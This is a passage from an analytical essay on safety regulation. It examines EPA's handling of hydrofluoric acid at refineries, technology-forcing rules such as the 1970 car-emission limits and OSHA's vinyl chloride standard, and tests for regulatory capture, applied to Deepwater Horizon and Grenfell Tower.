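The finding may not apply to HF. A factory that releases a toxic solvent into the air is losing something it paid for, so a manager who studies the problem may find a change that saves money. A refiner that studies HF is more likely to find that replacing it would cost several hundred million dollars and mostly benefit the refinery's neighbours. Refiners have also known about sulphuric acid as long as they have known about HF, so they would learn little from an analysis.

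In 2018, an explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, sent debris flying near a tank of HF, and much of the city had to evacuate. The tank did not leak. Husky had to rebuild much of the refinery, which is when changing the process should be cheapest. It considered alternatives but decided to keep HF and add safeguards. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company can easily analyze the alternatives in good faith and still keep HF.

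New Jersey is a more direct test, because it requires plants with very hazardous chemicals to review inherently safer technology but lets them decide whether to adopt it. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with such programs were no lower than the national rate, and it used this finding to justify the repeal. In 2022 EPA looked at New Jersey again and decided it could draw no conclusion, because the relevant industries there had zero to two accidents a year.

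EPA's later view was correct. Suppose New Jersey would average ten accidents a decade without the reviews, and the reviews prevented 30 percent of them, lowering the average to seven. Even if the reviews did nothing, there would be a 22 percent chance of seeing seven or fewer. Someone counting accidents could therefore easily miss either a large benefit or a complete failure. A better measure would be how many plants replaced a chemical or reduced their stocks after a review, compared with similar plants in other states.

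A duty to install whatever a plant's analysis finds practicable gives its managers a reason to find that very little is. EPA raises a version of this concern in its 2026 proposal, saying that the 2024 requirements might lead HF refineries to limit their consideration of more expensive options. The 2024 rule partly addressed the problem by requiring at least one measure in every cycle, so managers could not reject everything, but they could still choose the cheapest passive measure that qualified.

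The 2017 rule would have required the Philadelphia refinery to report on alternatives to HF. The 2024 rule would also have required it to add a safeguard, perhaps a blast wall, which might have protected other equipment but would not have stopped a corroded pipe elbow from bursting. Under either rule, the refinery could still have been using HF at the time of the explosion.

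## Rules that demand what industry cannot yet do

EPA has never made refineries give up hydrofluoric acid, although refiners were using the main alternative before the Second World War. Other American rules have demanded much more of industry. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut two pollutants by 90 percent in about five years, though nobody knew how. In 1974 OSHA limited a cancer-causing gas to a level that, as far as it knew, no manufacturer had reached. Both rules were performance standards, so a regulator can leave the method to firms and still require a great deal.

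### How a limit can be stricter than a mandate

Suppose ten factories release the same toxic gas. The cleanest releases 20 kilograms a year and most of the others about 60. A laboratory has built a small device that would cut releases to 5 kilograms, but nobody sells it yet. The regulator might write any of these rules.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Most a factory may release | Who chooses the method |
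|---|---|---|---|
| Match the cleanest factory | Limit based on existing technology | 20 kg | The firm |
| Reach 5 kg within five years | Technology-forcing rule | 5 kg | The firm |
| Install a filter that is already on sale | Technology mandate | No limit, but the filter achieves about 40 kg | The regulator |

The order to install a filter gives firms the least freedom but also protects the neighbours least. The 5-kilogram limit lets firms choose how to comply, yet it is eight times as strict as the level the filter achieves.

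Congress adopted water pollution limits based on existing technology in 1972, after another approach had failed. *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards* (McCubbin, 2006) explains that the earlier law told states to decide how clean each river should be. To act against a factory, officials had to prove that it had made the river too dirty, which was so cumbersome that they rarely tried. The new law let EPA hold every plant to what the best equipment available to its industry could achieve. The Clean Air Act has used a similar method for toxic air pollutants since 1990. An existing plant must generally do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12 percent in its industry.

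Choosing the "best" technology takes more than technical judgment. McCubbin examined more than 100 of these regulations and found that EPA had to decide whether the extra protection was worth the extra cost, and that it often did so without publishing what it knew about how toxic the pollutants were.

These limits are fairly easy to defend in court, because the regulator can point to a plant that already complies. But they never require more than the industry's leader has already done, which may be little if the whole industry has been slow to improve.

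A technology-forcing rule is meant to solve this problem. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines it as an emissions limit with a deadline, which firms can meet with any technology, including technologies that have worked in experiments or pilot tests but are not yet in wide commercial use. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, add that a regulator can also force technology by naming one that isn't ready. (CPSC's table-saw proposal was not technology-forcing in this sense, because SawStop already sold a saw that could pass the test.)

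### Car emissions

In the 1950s a Los Angeles County supervisor, Kenneth Hahn, wanted to require pollution controls on new cars. The county's lawyers told him he couldn't until a satisfactory device was on the market, which gave carmakers a reason not to market one. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

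In 1970 Congress lost patience and amended the Clean Air Act. Cars from the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the law allowed 1970 models to emit. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by a similar amount a year later. EPA set the limits for the first two pollutants at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, acknowledged that Congress was asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". A manufacturer could apply for one extra year if it had tried in good faith and the technology was still not available.

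Ford warned Congress that existing technology "would not permit us to continue to produce cars after January 1, 1975", according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, part of a campaign against exaggerated industry warnings, records a similar prediction from General Motors in 1972.

#### International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus (1973)

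In the spring of 1972, five manufacturers applied for the extra year. EPA refused, and four of them took the refusal to court. Manufacturers and their suppliers had tested about 500 cars, of which only one, a Chrysler, had met both limits. It had not covered the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply, so EPA had to predict how cars would perform as they aged. Its basic formula was:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

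The answer depended heavily on the deterioration factor. For Ford's cars EPA used about 0.8, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question independently, had used 2.5. A Ford that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under EPA's factor and pass easily, but 0.75 grams under the academy's, almost twice the limit. EPA had even less evidence for General Motors, so it took the emissions of a GM engine and assumed that catalysts tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on it.

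In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Harold Leventhal agreed that EPA could rely on a prediction but held that the agency had to show the prediction was reliable. He sent EPA's decision back to the agency.

Leventhal also considered what would happen if EPA turned out to be wrong. An EPA official had argued that refusing the extra year was the safer mistake, because EPA could still relax the limits if cars failed to meet them in 1975, whereas a delay would be almost impossible to take back once manufacturers had relied on it. Leventhal replied that relaxing the limits at the last minute would punish the firm that had tried hardest. Ford was ahead of General Motors. If GM missed the limits, the government would surely let it keep selling cars, since about one American job in seven depended on the industry. Ford would then have spent a lot of money on pollution controls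 that made its cars more expensive and less pleasant to drive than GM's.

A year's delay would also do little environmental harm, because the rules already required 1974 models to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars.

Leventhal was right that EPA's forecast was weak. But the manufacturers had produced most of the test data, and a firm that wants a delay has little reason to run tests that would show it doesn't need one. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *I Think I Can’t, I Think I Can’t…*, pointed out that cars from two Japanese firms, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (now Mazda), had already met the 1975 limits in EPA's own tests. Both firms made small cars, for which the limits were easier to meet, but their success makes it harder to believe that the Detroit carmakers had tried everything.

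#### The catalytic converter

In April 1973 EPA granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975 of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, with stricter ones in California. These were much weaker than the original limits, though slightly stricter than the ones Ford had offered to meet. Time reported that GM's chairman said he was "dismayed".

Manufacturers met the interim limits mainly with catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. According to the National Research Council, the share of new cars with this kind of catalyst rose from zero in the 1974 model year to 81 percent in 1975. Lead in petrol would have ruined the converters, so EPA ordered filling stations to sell unleaded.

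The original limits took much longer. As Lee and colleagues recount, Congress and EPA delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981. Congress also weakened the planned limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0 and delayed it until 1981. By then most new cars had a more advanced system that could control all three pollutants. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues find in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2022) that new American vehicles' emissions per mile have fallen by more than 99 percent since federal standards began in the late 1960s.

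It is harder to say how much of this the 1970 law caused. Lee and colleagues used patents to measure innovation in emission controls between 1970 and 1998. They conclude that the technology-forcing standards increased innovation, as earlier studies had found for power-plant scrubbers. They also conclude that American carmakers became more innovative relative to foreign rivals. But patents are a better measure of inventive effort than of cleaner air. A Department of Transportation study gives other reasons for the spread of the more advanced catalyst, including cheaper components and carmakers' wish to defend their market shares.

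The first converters are much clearer evidence. Fitting a converter to one car doesn't noticeably clean the air its owner breathes, so few buyers would have paid for one, yet four-fifths of new cars had one in the first year of the interim limits. The industry's costs in that period were significant, according to a study for the California Air Resources Board.

The short deadline probably influenced the choice of technology. Many experts thought the ordinary piston engine was inherently dirty, and Congress had hoped the law would push firms to develop other kinds. With only a few years to comply and billions of dollars invested in the old engine, American manufacturers concentrated on cleaning its exhaust, which a chemical engineer would call adding a safeguard instead of removing the hazard.

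### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that factories turn into PVC, the plastic used for pipes and flooring. In January 1974, B. F. Goodrich told the government that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer then found in at most about 30 people a year. By May, 13 workers in the industry were known to have died.

The industry's limit on exposure was 500 parts per million (ppm). In April OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm, but within days an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice at that level. No scientist at OSHA's hearings could name a safe level. In October OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, because this was about the lowest concentration it expected employers to be able to measure.

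OSHA had hired a consulting firm, Foster D. Snell, to study the cost. Snell thought plants making vinyl chloride could not be confident of getting below an average of 2 to 5 ppm, or PVC plants below 10 to 15 ppm. It expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise by about 4 percent if its producers had to reach 2 to 5 ppm, and by about 72 percent if the limit was the lowest detectable level. Manufacturers cited the report in court and said they would never reach 1 ppm by engineering. OSHA conceded that plants would not soon reach it for every job, but thought that in time they could do so for most jobs most of the time.

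In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), a federal appeals court upheld the limit and held that OSHA could require improvements that depended on technology nobody had yet developed. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice, wrote for the court that the manufacturers "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". He noted that they had also called 50 ppm impossible and then made great progress within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in a few months.

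Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975) describes the court's discussion of feasibility as rather brief. Clark did accept a much less precise forecast than the one Leventhal had rejected two years before. But under OSHA's rule, a plant that could not bring the air down to 1 ppm through engineering could stay open as long as its workers wore respirators, so a wrong forecast would not close the industry. Waiting was also more dangerous, since more workers might develop a fatal cancer.

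Plants met the limit for much less than predicted. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, compared forecasts with results for eight OSHA rules. It reported that the industry had spent $228 million to $278 million to comply with the vinyl chloride rule, about a quarter of the roughly $1 billion forecast. Manufacturers had sealed and automated equipment and found better ways to strip leftover gas out of the finished plastic. They could also reuse some of the gas they had been losing, since it was a raw material.

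This is good evidence that cost forecasts based on existing equipment can be far too high, because they leave out what engineers will invent once they have to. But eight rules are a small sample, and OSHA had managed to issue all of them. If a forecast was so alarming that the agency abandoned a rule, nobody would find out what that rule would have cost.

### Airbags

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation required seat belts in all new cars, but most people didn't wear them. Two years later it proposed "passive" restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers could use airbags or automatic seat belts, which were attached to the door and closed around the occupant.

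Justice Byron White counted about 60 official notices on this rule in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). For a time manufacturers could instead fit a device that stopped the car from starting until the occupants had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it. In 1976 the transportation secretary found passive restraints feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist them too. His successor brought it back in 1977, to take effect between the 1982 and 1984 model years. By then both types of passive restraint had been on the road in thousands of cars, so the rule was no longer technology-forcing in the way the early versions had been.

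The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and in 1980 it lowered the estimate to 9,000. NHTSA had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Most of these belts would be easy to detach. A car with a detachable belt met the standard when it left the factory, but it was no safer than an old car if the owner unclipped the belt and left it that way.

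In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA repealed the rule. It argued that manufacturers would spend about $1 billion on belts that might do almost no good. State Farm and other insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered accepting only airbags. Justice White noted that NHTSA's explanation did not contain a single sentence on this option. Five justices also thought NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly, because an occasional user who reattached one would be protected on every later trip until somebody detached it again.

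The ruling required better reasons but didn't require airbags. According to a Department of Justice brief, the replacement rule began to take effect in September 1986 and still allowed either device, including detachable belts. In 1991 Congress specifically required airbags for both front seats in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. Several manufacturers were already fitting them by then, so the mandate didn't create the airbag, but it did stop manufacturers from choosing the cheaper belts.

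NHTSA has since estimated that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017, including 2,790 in 2017. That annual figure is far below the old forecasts of 9,000 to 12,000 a year, which covered all passive restraints and were made when only a small minority of drivers wore belts. States began to require belt use in 1984. By 2017 about 90 percent of people in front seats wore belts, and NHTSA estimated that belts saved nearly 15,000 lives that year. As forecast, restraints saved many people, but most of the benefit came from ordinary belts and laws requiring their use.

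### California's electric-car quota

Success stories about technology-forcing tend to leave out California's first attempt to force electric cars. In 1990 the state's Air Resources Board required that 2 percent of the cars the seven largest carmakers offered for sale there in 1998 have no exhaust emissions. The share was to rise to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. The rule did not name a technology, but only battery cars could realistically meet it in time, so in practice it came close to mandating them.

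Carmakers said that batteries were too heavy and expensive, and that few people would buy cars with such a short range. They were largely right about the 1990s. In 1995 an expert panel appointed by the board reported that better batteries would not be ready in commercial quantities by 1998. The next year the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 in return for the manufacturers' promise to build a limited number of demonstration cars. It kept the 10 percent quota for 2003, but carmakers challenged the revised program in court, and the board changed it again to give more credit for hybrids and fuel cells. General Motors leased roughly a thousand of its EV1 electric cars, then took them back and crushed most of them.

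Judged by its own timetable, the rule failed. Defenders of the quota say it kept research on batteries and electric motors alive, and more than a fifth of new cars sold in California in 2023 had no exhaust emissions. That defence has some merit, but cheap lithium-ion batteries, first developed mostly for portable electronics, were probably more important.

The quota differed from the 1970 law in three ways that help explain the result. Carmakers could improve a catalyst by testing many versions of it, while an electric car that could compete with petrol needed a different battery chemistry. Buyers who disliked electric cars could also choose petrol ones, whereas they could not easily avoid converters because every new car had to meet the 1975 emission limits. Finally, a limit of zero left no room for an interim standard like the one that put converters on most 1975 models.

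### The conditions for success

Researchers often use the 1970 law to study when technology-forcing works (e.g. Gerard and Lave, 2005, *Implementing technology-forcing policies*). The four cases here are too few to prove a general theory, but they show why firms invest in response to some threats and not others.

Let C be the cost of meeting a limit, L the firm's loss if the government punishes it for missing the limit, and p the chance that the government does so. If spending C guarantees that the firm meets the limit, a firm that cares only about money will invest when C is less than p × L.

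A smaller penalty can work better than a larger one if managers think the government is more likely to impose it. Suppose compliance would cost a firm $500 million and the penalty is to close its factories, at a loss of $10 billion. If managers see only a 2 percent chance of closure, the expected cost is $200 million, and they will wait. Now suppose the penalty is $300 a car on five million cars, or $1.5 billion. If they see an 80 percent chance of having to pay, the expected cost is $1.2 billion, and they will invest.

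The 1970 law relied on the larger kind of penalty. It allowed a fine of up to $10,000 for each car sold without EPA's approval. That was more than most new cars cost, so the fines would effectively have shut down a big manufacturer. Leventhal wrote that the government would undoubtedly never shut the industry down, and the carmakers surely knew this.

The chance of punishment also depends on the other firms. The government can hardly punish every manufacturer if they all miss the deadline, but if one succeeds it can be much tougher on the rest, because people can still buy cars. Leventhal accepted that the law could reduce the range of models as long as the basic demand for new cars was met. The manufacturers therefore had an interest in failing together, which makes the alleged conspiracy of the 1960s relevant. An outsider like Honda can also be very useful to a regulator, because a single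 working car is better evidence that a standard can be met than any forecast.

A deadline has to leave enough time for the work, or nobody will take it seriously. Carmakers needed about two years just to prepare their factories for a new model, so most of the invention had to happen in the first three years after the 1970 law. To judge whether a date is realistic, and so whether to keep or relax it, an agency needs technical knowledge that doesn't come from the firms it regulates. EPA had too little in 1972 and filled the gaps with assumptions. California's battery panel gave the board an independent answer, although that answer supported the industry.

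The target must also be measurable, as carbon monoxide in exhaust and vinyl chloride in factory air were, and it must be the right thing to measure. The airbag rule failed the second requirement because it covered the car as it left the factory, while safety depended on what the owner later did with the belt.

Finally, some firms will miss even a reasonable deadline, so the rule needs a waiver that doesn't reward them for it. OSHA's fallback did this fairly well, because a plant that missed 1 ppm still had to pay for respirators and keep improving its equipment. EPA's interim limits of 1973 also kept some pressure on manufacturers to improve. Congress addressed the problem more directly in 1977 with section 206(g) of the Clean Air Act, which lets EPA allow makers of heavy trucks and engines to sell engines that miss a new standard if they pay a penalty on each one. EPA must set the penalty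 high enough to remove the competitive disadvantage of firms that comply, and must increase it over time. With a similar penalty on cars, General Motors could have stayed open in 1975 without putting Ford at a disadvantage for being ahead.

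## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from other explanations

A firm that faces a penalty for missing a safety standard can spend money on meeting the standard or on making the penalty less likely. Suppose again that compliance would cost $500 million and that managers see an 80 percent chance of a $1.5 billion penalty. If $5 million of lobbying cut that chance to 20 percent, the expected penalty would fall from $1.2 billion to $300 million, and complying would cost more than lobbying and risking the penalty.

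Because firms often have this motive, critics tend to suspect regulatory capture when an agency knows of a safer technology and doesn't require it. They may be right, but an agency might make the same decision because the law gives it no choice, because it isn't sure the technology works, or because the technology costs too much.

### From Stigler to a stricter test

The modern theory of capture comes largely from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry might want subsidies, fixed prices, curbs on rival products or barriers against new competitors. It often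 prefers barriers to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. Voters put up with this, he argued, because following and voting on every such policy would take each of them more effort than it was worth.

Stigler's main evidence came from limits on the weight of trucks, which every state had by the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mostly on short journeys, so he expected railways to fight them hardest where rail journeys were short. He found that the limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in a state's average rail haul. The limits were also higher where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better.

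These correlations are suggestive, but good roads can bear heavier trucks, which is a legitimate reason for a higher limit. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are stronger evidence. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, even though the number of stations served doesn't affect how much a truck damages the road.

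Later writers often inferred capture just from who gained. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new railway regulator because it would come to share the railways' point of view. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, but it shows only what Olney expected.

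Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test. Anyone who claims capture should state what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone else could show the statement to be wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they should show that the industry meant to cause the shift and acted effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

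Defining the public interest is the hardest part. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works fairly well when an agency ignores its instructions, but it helps little when an industry got what it wanted written into the statute.

Capture also varies in strength. Suppose a rule would bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year, and lobbying reduces this to $60 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule. If lobbying turns the benefit into a loss, the capture is strong, and the government should repeal or completely replace the rule. They call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens regulation or its enforcement, as when a firm persuades a safety agency to leave out a costly requirement. Stigler, by contrast, mostly described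 industries that wanted more regulation.

Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that their standard may miss real cases, since firms rarely document an intent to harm the public. They accept this because they think false accusations are currently more common. That trade-off is reasonable for scholars, but a legislature deciding whether to reform an agency can't always wait for proof of intent.

### Money, information and outlook

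In the traditional account of capture, firms may donate to legislators who then pressure an agency, or an official may favor the industry in the hope of a better-paid job there. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. But agencies and firms both need people who understand the industry, so some of this movement would happen even if no official traded decisions for money or a job.

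Firms can also gain control through information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how an American agency must consider everything that people submit about a proposed rule, with almost no limit on length or relevance. Well-funded groups can keep sending technical comments, holding meetings and threatening appeals until the agency's staff can barely cope. Groups with less money drop out, and the agency hears mostly from the firms it regulates. (Governments that write AI laws may depend on developers for information in a similar way.)

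Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and no firm intends to overwhelm them. The unintentional version would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since nobody set out to change the policy. People living near a dangerous plant would be no safer, but the remedy would be different. Stricter ethics rules would do nothing, but public funding for other groups or limits on submissions might help.

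Kwak writes about what he calls cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. He thinks officials are more likely to accept a position from people they regard as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. In experiments, researchers sorted participants into arbitrary groups, and participants gave more money to members of their own group. Participants also made better offers to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the label was in effect random. Kwak tells of an official from a bank regulator who said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken him for a member of the new consumer-protection agency.

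The experiments show that people have these biases, but not that the biases determine what goes into a regulation. Kwak admits that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he adds that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. He still thinks regulators should guard against more than bribery, and he is probably right, because rotating staff or hiring people from different backgrounds takes little effort compared with the harm a bad rule does.

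### Four explanations and what they predict

There are at least four possible explanations for an agency setting a performance standard when it could have required a safer technology, and each should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | The agency's record | Its treatment of evidence | What it does when things change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | Legal advice that it lacks the power, or requests for more | Accepts that the technology is safer, but says it can't require it | Acts if the legislature grants the power; better technology makes no difference |
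| Technical uncertainty | Trials, expert disagreement, lists of open questions | Weighs results for and against the technology in the same way | Acts once trials settle the main doubts |
| Cost | Estimates of costs and benefits, with a stated threshold | Uses the same method whichever answer it gives | Reconsiders when the price falls or the estimated harm rises |
| Capture | Industry contacts followed by changes that staff can't explain | Demands more proof for strict rules than for lax ones | Finds a new reason when the old one no longer applies |

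The most useful evidence is much more likely under capture than under the other explanations. To use invented figures, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that capture explains a decision, then learns that the industry lobbied for it. Lobbying might be present in 95 percent of cases of capture, but also in 80 percent of the others, because firms oppose most expensive rules. The probability of capture then rises only to 34 percent, so a list of lobbying meetings is much weaker evidence than people think. Suppose instead that the person learns the agency abandoned one reason after another while keeping the same decision. If that happens in 40 percent of cases of capture and 10 percent of the others, the probability rises from 30 to 63 percent.

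EPA's reversals on safer chemical processes are hard to classify. Legal limits are a poor explanation, because EPA still says it can require at least an analysis. A change in technology is also a poor explanation, because the main alternative to hydrofluoric acid is the same as before. EPA's chief stated reason is cost, but between 2024 and 2026 the agency changed which accidents it weighed against that cost. Trade groups asked for changes and would get much of what they wanted, which fits capture. But the reversals also followed changes of president, and an administration that already favoured deregulation might have made them without any lobbying. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elections is less likely to count as capture, though few voters know about the refinery units that use hydrofluoric acid. The public evidence can't distinguish capture from ordinary politics without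 internal documents showing whether lobbying changed officials' plans.

### Offshore drilling and the acoustic trigger

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. The well had a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed. Its last resort was a pair of blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. The crew could trigger the blades through cables from the rig, and an automatic "deadman" system was supposed to trigger them if the rig lost contact. The rig didn't have an acoustic trigger, a backup that sends the command through the water as sound.

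In 2000 the regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), told operators that a backup system for activating the blowout preventer was essential in deep water, but it let them choose the type. Norway and Brazil in effect required acoustic triggers. In 2003 a consultancy working for MMS advised against acoustic triggers because they were expensive and might not work reliably near a plume of gas and drilling mud, and MMS left them optional.

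The law allowed MMS to require a trigger. Under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the Interior Department had to require the "best available and safest technologies" on new drilling operations if they were economically feasible and a failure would have serious effects, unless the extra benefit clearly didn't justify the cost. Cost doesn't convincingly explain why MMS left the decision to operators. Press reports put the price of a trigger at about $500,000, roughly what BP paid to rent the rig for a day. The doubts about reliability were more serious, but they were a better reason to run trials or study Norway's experience than to let operators decide.

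An acoustic trigger probably would not have helped. Two days after the explosion, remotely operated vehicles activated the blades directly, and the oil kept flowing. A forensic examination in 2011 found that the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the reach of the blades. The Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the deadman system had probably fired on the first night and still failed to seal the well. An acoustic signal would have closed the same blades on the same bent pipe. It might have worked if someone had sent it before the pipe buckled, but the crew could still have used the ordinary controls then.

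The way MMS wrote its other rules is better evidence of industry influence. MMS relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade group. In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed, concluded that API's lobbying role compromised its ability to set reliable safety standards (quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*). The commission thought these standards had come to reflect what almost every operator could already achieve, so MMS could adopt them without making anyone much safer.

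After Piper Alpha, MMS considered requiring offshore operators to have a safety management plan. The industry argued for a voluntary programme instead, and API wrote one. MMS first asked for comments on the idea in 1991, but a binding rule came only in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. According to Oil & Gas IQ, the commission found that this kind of resistance to stronger oversight helped explain the disaster.

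This comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The public interest in managing the risk of a blowout was clear, the industry openly opposed a requirement, and for 19 years it got what it asked for. But there are other explanations for the delay. MMS had fewer than 60 inspectors for more than 3,000 facilities (the Center for Public Integrity's *Eight years after Deepwater Horizon, is another disaster waiting to happen*). Bob Graham, a co-chairman of the commission, said that regulators lacked expertise and that the government had consistently put its wish for oil revenue ahead of safety (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*). Revenue goes to the Treasury, so an agency that pursued it too eagerly might have been serving Congress more than the oil companies. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan makes a similar argument in Carpenter and Moss's book.

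The scandals at MMS are also weaker evidence of capture than they look. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* cites reports from 2008 on improper relationships between oil companies and MMS staff, but those staff worked in a programme that collected royalties in the form of oil and did not write drilling rules. A later investigation found that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from companies. That is more relevant, but it doesn't explain decisions made in Washington.

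It is also hard to say what better rules would have achieved. In their testimony to Congress, Graham and Reilly (2011) described several errors that together caused the blowout. In one, the crew lowered the pressure in the well to test whether oil or gas would flow in, and misread the result. MMS did not require this test or say how to interpret it. The National Academies thought a stricter requirement might have led someone to notice in the data that the well was not sealed. That rule would have been cheap and more likely to prevent the disaster than an acoustic trigger, but it got far less public attention.

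### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a kitchen spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, builders had covered the tower with panels of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

England's building regulations set a goal for outside walls, which had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account the building's height, use and position. A government guide called Approved Document B explained how to comply. One part accepted panels rated Class 0, a rating based on how a product's surface behaved in small-scale tests. A metal-faced panel could get this rating even if its core was plastic. Another part said that insulation and "filler material" on tall buildings should be of limited combustibility, but people disagreed about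 whether this included a panel's core.

The public inquiry, led by retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. It found that manufacturers had been systematically dishonest. Arconic, which made the panels, had withheld test results showing that the panels performed much worse when bent into the box-like "cassette" shape used on Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had added fire-resistant boards to a test in 2014 and then hidden this from customers. The inquiry also criticised the bodies that tested and certified these products. One was the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, which had become too close to its industry customers.

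However, the inquiry found that the government had known about the danger for years. In 2001 a test for the government showed that panels with this kind of core burned violently. Officials did not publish the result or tighten the rules. In 2013, after a fire in another London tower block killed six people, a coroner asked for clearer guidance, but the housing department did not treat the request as urgent. The inquiry concluded that the department had become so committed to deregulation that it neglected even risks to people's lives.

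A legal limit doesn't explain this, because ministers could change the regulations whenever Parliament allowed it, and did so the year after the fire. Technical uncertainty might explain why a builder chose the panels, since manufacturers had hidden the evidence, but it can't excuse officials who had seen the 2001 test. Cost might explain why the government didn't ban the panels, but it is a poor explanation for leaving the guidance ambiguous, which saved very little money.

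Whether this was capture depends on whose decision is in question. The manufacturers deliberately misled certifiers and customers, which clearly affected which products reached the market, but it is much less clear that they caused the department's inaction. The inquiry mainly blamed complacency and a deregulation policy that elected ministers had chosen. Businesses had often called for less regulation, but the public findings don't show that particular firms caused that policy and that it then affected the fire guidance, which is the evidence Carpenter and Moss would want.

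In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals and some other buildings with a floor at least 18 metres above the ground. With limited exceptions, materials had to meet one of the top two European fire classes. The ban was much closer to a technology mandate than the old goal was. The engineer Dame Judith Hackitt, who led a government review after the fire, had recommended keeping rules based on outcomes and making people more accountable for them. Kingspan, another insulation manufacturer, lobbied against a ban, but the government imposed it anyway, which suggests that the industry's influence had limits once the public was paying attention. Non-combustible cladding had been available long before the fire, so new technology can't explain the timing.

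### Power-plant scrubbers

In the last case, unlike in the other two, the industry that gained wanted a technology mandate. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. In 1971 EPA limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the coal they burned. A plant could meet the limit by installing a scrubber to wash the gas out of its exhaust or by buying low-sulphur coal, much of which came from the western states. The second option threatened mines in the East and Midwest, where much of the coal was high in sulphur.

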